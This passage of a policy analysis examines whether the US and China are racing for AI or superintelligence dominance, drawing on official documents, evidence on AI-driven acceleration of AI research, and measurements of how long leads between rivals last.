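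The change makes official documents harder to interpret. White House staff have already applied the new term to earlier policies. Inside the Suits found that the White House fact sheet for the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" of March 2026 and to the Biden administration's "SI policies". The slogan on the White House website changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI" during October. A count of how often American officials mention superintelligence will therefore show a sudden rise in autumn 2026 that reflects no change in what they expect.

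Using the term has also become a sign of political loyalty. Trump has called people who don't use it "the enemy", but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". On 4 December, Trump himself said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", the kind of worry he had ridiculed in September.

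On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord leaves room for future laws. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves. The accord is about safety and contains no prediction about who will rule the world, although Basu notes that Trump increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy.

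In an interview recorded on 6 November and broadcast two days later, Trump said he did not "mind guardrails" provided they did not put the country "in a deep second position". Inside the Suits also has him describing Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, as "all in to SI". By saying "deep", Trump spoke as if second place came in degrees, which suits an ordinary industrial contest better. Someone who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule permanently should find any second place intolerable, because losing by three months would be as final as losing by five years. But Trump was improvising and may not have chosen the adjective with care.

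### Chinese documents

American writers most often cite the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. Graham Webster, Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania translated it for the American think tank New America. In their translation, the plan's goal is for China's AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030 and make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center".

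The Chinese text is a little less definite. *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the goal might be to become *a* major centre of AI innovation. The State Council also wrote of building a first-mover advantage. It listed general AI as a research topic, not as the goal of the plan, and did not claim that being first would bring a permanent advantage.

Chinese military writers expected AI to change how wars are fought. They use the word "intelligentized" for warfare that relies on AI for sensing, planning and weapons, much as "informatized" warfare relies on computers and networks. The Chinese government wrote in the official English version of its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Kania, who studied this literature for the Center for a New American Security in 2017, found Chinese officers discussing a battlefield "singularity",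 a point at which combat would move too fast for humans to follow. Some saw a chance to overtake the American military by moving early into a new kind of war, without first matching its existing strengths. This theory is about using AI to gain an advantage in fighting between armies, and doesn't amount to a plan for ruling the world with a superintelligence.

In October 2018, Xi spoke about AI to a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership. In the translation by Kania and Creemers, he called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. He wanted China to be in the front ranks of research and to control its own core technologies. These are the goals of a country that was behind and worried about depending on foreign suppliers.

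At another Politburo study session, in April 2025, Xi Jinping again stressed self-reliance, told officials to prioritize applications, and called AI a public good for the world. ChatGPT had been out for more than two years by then, and American companies were openly trying to build AGI, so his emphasis on applications was deliberate.

The State Council turned this into targets for how widely people and companies use AI when it issued its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. It wanted intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and it expected China to have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The Party's proposals for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) continue in the same direction and call on the country to seize the high ground in industrial uses of AI.

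China presents itself differently abroad. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which the foreign ministry published in English, the government again described AI as a potential "international public good". Premier Li Qiang warned at the same time that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Both messages appeal to countries that are unlikely to build advanced AI themselves.

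By 2026 the tone was harsher. *Tokenpolitik*, by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Beijing accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". At the time, the United States was considering investigating whether Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Jensen and Atalan also describe a speech in which Xi presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order.

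"Hegemonism" is one of the oldest terms in Chinese diplomacy, and Chinese governments have used it against both the Soviet Union and the United States. Its appearance here shows that Beijing objects to American control over AI, but not whether Chinese leaders think that control could become permanent.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, sounded more worried. In September 2026 he wrote that AI was "the main battleground for global technological competition" and that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. He also singled out two American models for their hacking abilities, according to RTL Today. Chen's job is to protect Communist Party rule, and he was writing about a danger that already existed.

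The documents can be compared on the points that matter for the claim.

| Document or statement | Aim or main wording | AGI or superintelligence | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, February 2019 | Continued leadership | Not mentioned | None given |
| US AI commission, March 2021 | Winning the technology competition | Argument doesn't depend on it | A lead that China could end within a decade |
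| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Leading the world in safe AI | Frontier models instead | A lead the country could lose |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | A Manhattan Project-like programme | AGI is the goal | None given |
| Special Competitive Studies Project memo, January 2025 (unofficial) | Dominance | AGI is the goal | A century |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | "Global AI dominance" | Not mentioned | To be sustained |
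| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Unchallenged" dominance | Argument doesn't depend on it | To be maintained |
| Trump at the UN, September 2026 | "Whoever wins Superintelligence wins" | Only as a new name for AI | An intention to stay ahead |
| Chinese AI plan, July 2017 | World-leading levels by 2030 | A research topic | None given |
| Xi to the Politburo, 2018 and 2025 | The initiative, self-reliance, applications | Not the focus | None given |
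| AI Plus, August 2025 | Use of AI throughout the economy | Not the focus | Targets to 2035 |

### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Americans who advocate a race to superintelligence usually assume that China is racing too. If Beijing mainly wants its factories and hospitals to use AI, the two countries may still compete intensely, but not to build superintelligence first.

There is good evidence that some people in China want AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project names two institutes that openly aim to build it, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who runs the second, proposed in 2023 that China treat AGI as it once treated its atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and satellite programmes. In the private sector, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba's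 chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step on the way to superintelligence.

It is harder to show that the government shares this goal. The Special Competitive Studies Project calls the two institutes national programmes, but two research institutes fall far short of a Manhattan Project. The memo also cites Xi's wish to lead the world in AI by 2030 as evidence about AGI, but its source is the 2017 plan, which set a target for AI in general.

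In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. American commentators often translate this as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include the chatbots that had just become popular. The phrase appeared in a report on a meeting about the economy. The Politburo may have been adopting AGI as a national goal or telling officials not to miss the technology behind ChatGPT.

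In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never be.

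This is more convincing than a simple yes or no, partly because China's leaders and companies can pursue different goals. Xi can tell the Politburo to focus on applications while Liang tries to build AGI with private money, and the state can support both. Jensen and Atalan stress that private companies remain central to Chinese innovation, while the government supplies capital, subsidised computing and protection from foreign pressure. If a Chinese company did build AGI, the government would probably take an interest even if it had not planned the project.

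According to CSIS, China set up an $8 billion national AI investment fund in 2025 and followed it with a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. An increase of that size shows that Beijing takes AI very seriously. It doesn't show whether Beijing wants to train a more capable model or run existing ones for millions of factories and offices, because either goal would justify building data centres.

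Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, with Beijing's support. This suggests that Beijing does not expect one of the next two models to decide who rules the world, since a government that did would have a strong reason to keep them secret. But giving models away also makes sense for a country that is behind, because it wins users and puts pressure on the prices American companies can charge. Beijing could stop allowing it as soon as a Chinese model was far enough ahead to be worth hiding.

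A shortage of advanced chips also makes AI Plus harder to interpret as evidence, because a government that can't buy enough chips to train the largest models might concentrate on applications whatever it believed about AGI. Wide use of AI could also lead to what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, so China could be following one of the routes to dominance even if it ignored AGI.

Trump's remark that Xi is "all in to SI" is little evidence that Xi is pursuing superintelligence, because Trump uses "SI" to mean AI. He could be describing Xi's commitment to AI Plus, China's policy of adopting AI across its economy.

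Stokes also doubts that building AGI would make a country dominant. The state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by using it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and he thinks this might sometimes be unworkable. But his advice to Washington shows that he takes the possibility of dominance seriously. He wants American officials to rehearse how and when they might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the country that comes second still has time to catch up.

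### What the wording can show

Official language is weak evidence of what leaders believe, because they choose it for particular audiences. The Special Competitive Studies Project promised a century of dominance in a memo where it also asked for several large programmes and an infrastructure bank. Trump spoke to the United Nations while other governments were calling for controls on AI, and the next day Kratsios told the Security Council that countries should not create new international structures that might hold back innovation. Saying "we must win" is useful for seeking money from Congress and for opposing international rules, whether or not the speaker believes it.

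The Trump administration also uses the word "dominance" often. In February 2025 Trump created a National Energy Dominance Council to increase the production of oil, gas and electricity, and the name was not understood as a claim to permanent world rule. When the same officials write about AI dominance, they most likely mean that they want American companies to be far ahead and foreign customers to buy from them.

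Chinese documents, by contrast, are biased toward understating any ambition to dominate. The Communist Party has promised for decades that China will never seek hegemony, so an official who hoped to dominate the world through AI could not say so in a published plan. The absence of such language is therefore poor evidence that nobody in Beijing hopes for it.

American officials may also hold stronger beliefs about AI than their documents express. Biden's memorandum was about frontier models and did not convey how soon officials expected extraordinarily capable systems. His adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected such systems soon, quite possibly during Trump's term. He thought that they would bring economic, military and intelligence advantages, and that American leadership was fundamental to national security.

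High-stakes decisions are better evidence of what a government believes than speeches. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a 25 per cent share. A president convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would rule permanently would have little reason to let America's only serious rival buy the hardware in exchange for that share. Supporters of the sales replied that China would otherwise build its own chips sooner, and that it was better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones. Their argument depends on a long commercial contest in which market share still matters in ten years.

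## Whether self-improving AI would turn a small lead into a large one

A government that expects a long commercial contest assumes that the country in second place will stay close enough to catch up. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is the main reason to doubt this. A country three months ahead might use its AI to improve that same AI so quickly that its rivals could not catch up. This would require progress to accelerate, and rivals not to speed up in the same way soon afterwards. The evidence for acceleration became much stronger in 2026, but there is very little evidence about whether rivals would fail to keep up.

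### How the loop works

AI companies already use AI to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. In their 2025 Forethought paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do the whole research process, from choosing a question to training the improved system, a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers would find better training methods and neural network designs, which get more out of the same chips. The company could then run more copies of its AI, or smarter ones, and they would find the next improvement sooner.

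Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for runaway AI self-improvement that needs no new hardware. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might also speed up chip design and manufacturing. But chip factories take years to build today, so a lead of a few months would matter first in software.

Better software doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson weigh this against the growing number of AI researchers in their model. The key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 41 per cent more efficient if r is 0.5.

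Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers are there to do it, so the pace stays the same. At r = 2, the next doubling takes only 1.41 times as much work, and the researchers finish it in 71 per cent of the time. At r = 0.5 it takes four times as much work and therefore twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

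2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one.

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. For example, if software efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every 18 months, r would be 1.5. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put r above 1. The estimate is very uncertain, and in a follow-up paper Davidson and Houlden use values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 near the middle.

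Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. At r = 3.6, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 15 months. At r = 1.2, they take about three years. At r = 0.4, the second doubling alone takes 17 months and the third takes four years, so progress keeps slowing. Even with a high r, progress must eventually slow as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

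### What acceleration does to a lead

Acceleration can turn a modest lead in capability into a large one, even if the lead in time stays the same. If two developers' AIs double in capability every six months, on whatever scale, and one developer is three months ahead, the leader's AI is 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month instead, the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI 2^3, or 8, times as capable.

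If the follower speeds up in the same way three months after the leader, it stays three months behind, however fast both are moving. If progress levels off, the follower closes the eightfold gap three months later.

The result depends on when the follower speeds up. The table shows the position six months after the leader's doubling time falls from six months to one month.

| When the follower speeds up | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's | Lead in time |
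|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader | 1.4 | About two weeks |
| Three months later | 8 | Three months |
| Never | 45 | 33 months |

Acceleration alone makes a lead larger in capability but not longer in time. To make it longer, the leader needs something, such as enough chips, that the follower still lacks when the follower reaches the same level of capability. If the capability of the leader's AI doubles every month and that of the follower's every two months, the follower falls another month behind with every doubling. Copying or stealing the leader's methods would shorten the lead.

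A leader with an eightfold advantage might have only three months to use it, which matters for the claim about dominance. If the advantage is in software efficiency, it could mean eight times as many copies of the same AI on the same chips. Those copies would be a very useful workforce, but it isn't obvious that they could do things the rival's AI could never do.

### What AI companies report about their own research

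Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also wrote that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without human help, and that this capability was not inevitable.

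Writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, for several reasons that Thomas Kwa gives in a July 2026 note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. AI may need more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may also write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that is worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. Some researchers may enjoy having AI build things they don't need. Research also involves more than coding. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and the other work doesn't speed up, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

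Anthropic published a more direct measure in September. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In about 90 per cent of the work, Claude could at least do large parts of the task under close human direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

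*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned a level of automation.

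A count of tasks doesn't show how much faster the research goes, and Anthropic used its own model to judge Claude's importance. But if the evaluator exaggerated Claude's part, it should have done so for February too, so bias would explain the rise only if it had grown enormously in six months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He was arguing that companies should slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune reported in June, so it had a commercial reason to look far advanced.

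### How much faster progress has become

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

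METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability developed by the research group Epoch AI. Scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

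The estimated acceleration depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

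Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redactions are a small piece of evidence that the methods are useful, since a company would have little reason to hide methods it thought useless to competitors. With that evidence redacted, readers have to rely on METR's judgement about material that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

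*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses METR's numbers to estimate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. A simple calculation gives a similar figure, since 80 per cent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent.

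Assuming nobody deliberately slows progress down by much, all of them now expect that by the end of 2027 a company will probably have AI so good at research that the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of their methods, extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running), gives 2027 even without further acceleration. Another, extending the speed-ups that researchers report for themselves, gives mid-2028. The median was February 2027 when Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

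These forecasts don't independently confirm METR's finding, because METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. They have also moved in both directions. *AI 2027* described very fast progress, but in December 2025 the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. Lifland and colleagues wrote the November update quickly and say it may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

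Other measures suggest that some of the acceleration has a different cause. Epoch AI analyzed four measures of AI capability and found that progress on three sped up at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. New training methods can produce a jump like this whether people or AIs invented them. Progress on the fourth measure was steady. It comes from a test that allows AI only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for it, too little to detect a change reliably.

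### Surveys and trials

People who use AI in their work report large gains. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made their work three times as fast and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Answering the same question for each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic employees of a larger speed-up, about 12 times, from models the company uses internally.

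There are good reasons to doubt such answers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on only some tasks. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

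That trial used tools from early 2025, which are now badly out of date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites another METR study, which found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times, according to the AI Futures Project. Even allowing for better models at Anthropic, part of the difference probably arises because METR measured the speedup, while the survey asked staff to estimate it.

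Faster coding can also create a backlog of other work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October study in which AI agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

### Computing power, ideas and other limits

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AIs doing research, like human researchers, have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Cotra applies this objection to METR's estimate. AI becomes more capable because companies train it with more computing power and because better software uses that power more efficiently. If software normally contributes half of the growth in capability, it has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If it contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

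Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty, she takes a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares it to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Kwa's note gives a lower figure of 3.5 times for the increase in researchers' productivity that would double the pace of research and development. Much of the difference arises because Cotra includes growth in computing power in the progress being doubled and Kwa leaves it out.

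If Cotra is right, AI is already helping Anthropic's researchers far more than a doubling of progress suggests. But on the same assumptions, a hundred times as much labour would make software progress only ten times as fast. The limit could be tighter if extra thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. For example, if the pace of progress follows the harmonic mean of labour and experiments, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double it, because most of them would lack the chips to run experiments.

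*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which computing power for experiments is the only resource that drives better algorithms. Capability then grows in proportion to the growth of computing power, so the model rules out by assumption a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The paper compares computing power with OpenAI's progress from 2018 to 2025. People did nearly all the research in that period, so the comparison can't test whether the assumption would hold after a sudden increase in AI labour.

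Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software that is twice as efficient allows twice as many experiments on the same chips, the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers, and progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1. The reply is weaker if useful experiments have to be about as large as the best current models, because they may not come to need less compute. Under Cotra's assumption of equal importance, doubling the number of researchers would then increase research output by only 41 per cent, and r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. The argument therefore depends partly on whether small experiments can reliably predict what will work in large systems.

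Training also takes time. If every new generation of AI needs three months of training, a developer with a three-month lead is about one generation ahead. Eth and Davidson expect developers to shorten training runs as their methods improve, which would let progress keep accelerating. A developer could also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, but it isn't clear how much improvement this would allow.

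Cotra points out that even a company that has already sped up needs ever more labour to maintain its new pace, because ideas get harder to find, while its human workforce grows no faster than before. Progress would gradually fall back towards the old rate if AI's contribution stopped increasing. If it keeps increasing, the effect compounds, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

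Some parts of research may also resist automation. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. People who expect an explosion can reply that the human share is shrinking quickly, and Anthropic's rise from almost nothing to 26 per cent in six months supports them. It is less clear whether the last few per cent will be as easy to automate as the first.

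The researcher Ege Erdil expects these obstacles to matter for much longer than the AI Futures Project does. He has argued that research effort can't easily replace computing power and data. If he is right, a follower will have much more time to respond.

### What is known about gaps between rivals

Nearly all the detailed evidence of acceleration comes from one American company, Anthropic. Even METR's lower figure of 1.4 includes Anthropic's own models, so it doesn't measure how fast the company's competitors are improving. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Neither explanation shows whether Google or DeepSeek has sped up.

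The size of a lead depends more on the difference between the developers' paces than on the acceleration itself. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and then progresses at twice the old pace for a year. A rival that stays at the old pace would then need 15 months to reach the leader's year-end position. A rival that speeds up to 1.4 times the old pace would need about seven months, and one that doubles its pace on the same day as the leader would need six weeks.

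*My picture of the present in AI* uses informed guesswork to compare the leading American laboratories. It suggests that Anthropic's best internal models speed up its engineers more than OpenAI's do, and that Google DeepMind gets much less speedup from its own. It estimates that engineering is 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole is only about 1.15 times as fast, a much smaller overall effect than METR estimates. It also raises the possibility that many people at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power. If a leader sells its best research tools to its competitors, they can speed up almost as soon as it does.

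A leader could keep its strongest models to itself, and a rival would then have to wait until its own AI was good enough to speed up its research. How much the rival sped up would then depend on its chips. If experiments are the main bottleneck, a country with few chips would gain less from the same AI, and the lead in time would grow. If clever software can make up for a shortage of chips, an intelligence explosion is more likely, but a country short of chips could also repeat one more easily.

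## How long AI leads last before rivals catch up

A lead in AI helps a country dominate only if it can turn that lead into superiority before its rival catches up. Suppose one country is three months ahead. If its AI can disable the rival's military networks within two weeks, the lead is long enough. If the AI instead designs a missile defence that takes five years to build, the rival will have equally good AI for nearly all of that time, and can work out how to get past the defence or build its own.

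If one country's AI is three months ahead of its rival's, and both take two years to produce the same weapon, the leader has the weapon alone for three months. That could be enough to win a war, but the rival would have had 21 months to prepare with AI as good as the AI that designed it.

### Measuring the gap

Most public measurements of AI leads compare closed models, which run only on computers their developers control, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison also gives a rough estimate of the gap between the United States and China.

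*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a broad index of benchmarks. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

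Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at almost the same figure from METR's data on the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones do. Since the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, the gap is

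5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla also finds that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Raschka's figures show little sign of this.

The gap may be longer in hacking, the skill with the most direct military use. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). But CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general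 ability, since it matched a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and one from December 2025 overall.

### What public measurements miss

These measurements count from the date a company releases a model. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own at once, a public gap of three months means a real gap of six. If both wait equally long, the public gap equals the real one. Companies also leave some models unreleased. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, mentions a release that OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 over safety concerns.

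Anthropic deliberately held back Claude Mythos Preview, but this did not keep the model's capabilities exclusive for long. The company announced in April 2026 that the model could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access mainly to people defending important software. In May, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. In September, five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models of similar ability had arrived, with GLM-5.3 as its example. The full lead was longer than five months, because Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it.

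The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the private tests a better guide to the real gap.

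Even an accurately measured gap in benchmark scores may be a poor guide to the difference in usefulness. Mozilla finds that either the open or the closed model will do the job for tasks of up to about eight hours. On a longer task, though, a small difference in reliability can greatly change the chance of success. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps about 8 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed about 61 per cent of the time. If an attack on a well-defended network needs 50 such steps, a lead of a few benchmark points could mean that one country can carry it out and another can't.

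### The longer lead in chips

The United States is much further ahead in computing power than in models. In May 2025 it had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. That is roughly seven to one, the ratio that Dan Wang also gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack puts it at nine to one. Shares by location exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so China's usable share is somewhat larger.

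New computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If both countries' totals grow at that rate, a sevenfold gap is worth

log 7 / log 2.5 ≈ 2.1 years.

A lead of about two years in chips has produced a lead of two to ten months in models. One explanation, from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that export controls can hold back an entire industry more easily than a single training run. A country with a tenth of the chips can still gather enough to train one excellent model. The shortage becomes a problem when it wants to run thousands of experiments or serve the model to millions of users.

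Comparing single models leaves out much of the American advantage. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. A country with more AI workers might turn a new capability into working software and weapons sooner, and so benefit more from a short lead.

### How rivals catch up

Published research is one reason chips haven't produced a longer lead. Google researchers described the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that any competitor could read. Companies have since become more secretive, but their products still show rivals what is possible. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly, and described how it had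 trained the model. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled o1 at about one-thirtieth of the cost.

Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, lets a follower skip working out for itself how to produce good answers. The follower learns mainly what the better model already does, so distillation is better for staying close behind than for overtaking. It also requires access to the better model. A leader could block it by keeping its best model entirely to itself, but would then give up sales of that model.

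Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the fastest way to catch up, because a thief who copies the file has the same capability as the owner that day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it overnight by distillation or theft, and says the leading laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a state.

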